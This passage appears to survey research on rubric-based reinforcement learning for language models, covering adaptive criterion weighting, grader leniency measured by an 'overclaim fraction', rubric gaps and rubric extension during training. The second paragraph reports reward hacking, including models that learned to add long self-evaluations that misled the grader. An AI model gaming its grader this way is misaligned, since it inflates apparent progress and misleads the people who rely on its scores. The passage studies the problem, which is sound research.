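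Huang and colleagues adjust the weights during training because a model learns some criteria faster than others. Easy criteria, such as fluency, soon approach full marks while hard ones stay unmet, and with fixed weights, the model keeps being rewarded for both. Their method multiplies each weight by roughly (1 − s)², where s is the share of the maximum score that the current best answers reach on that criterion. The factor is 0.01 at s = 0.9 and 0.36 at s = 0.4, so the harder criterion's weight grows 36-fold relative to the easier one's. The better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed rule in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. It also improved scores on the criteria that had been hardest at the start.

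A model can also gain from lenient grading. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this with the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training grader passes but a stronger grader rejects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar figure for its medical model, comparing a grader from the same family as the training grader with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before training, the first grader passed answers that DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected on about a quarter of all the physicians' criteria. After training with a weighted sum, it did so on nearly half. The stronger grader can also be wrong, but the widening gap suggests that part of the apparent progress was specific to one family of graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier case in which models learned to add long self-evaluations that misled the grader.

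A grade computed from criterion scores does not reflect qualities that the rubric leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this and adds an irrelevant remark gets the same full marks as one that adds a useful fact, so training does not favor the useful answer. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the resulting error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, though the actual error may be much smaller.

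One way to fix gaps in a rubric is to extend it during training. In one study, o3-mini compared answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version at each step, and wrote new criteria for differences that the rubric didn't cover. This improved results by up to 8% over training with the original human-written rubrics alone.
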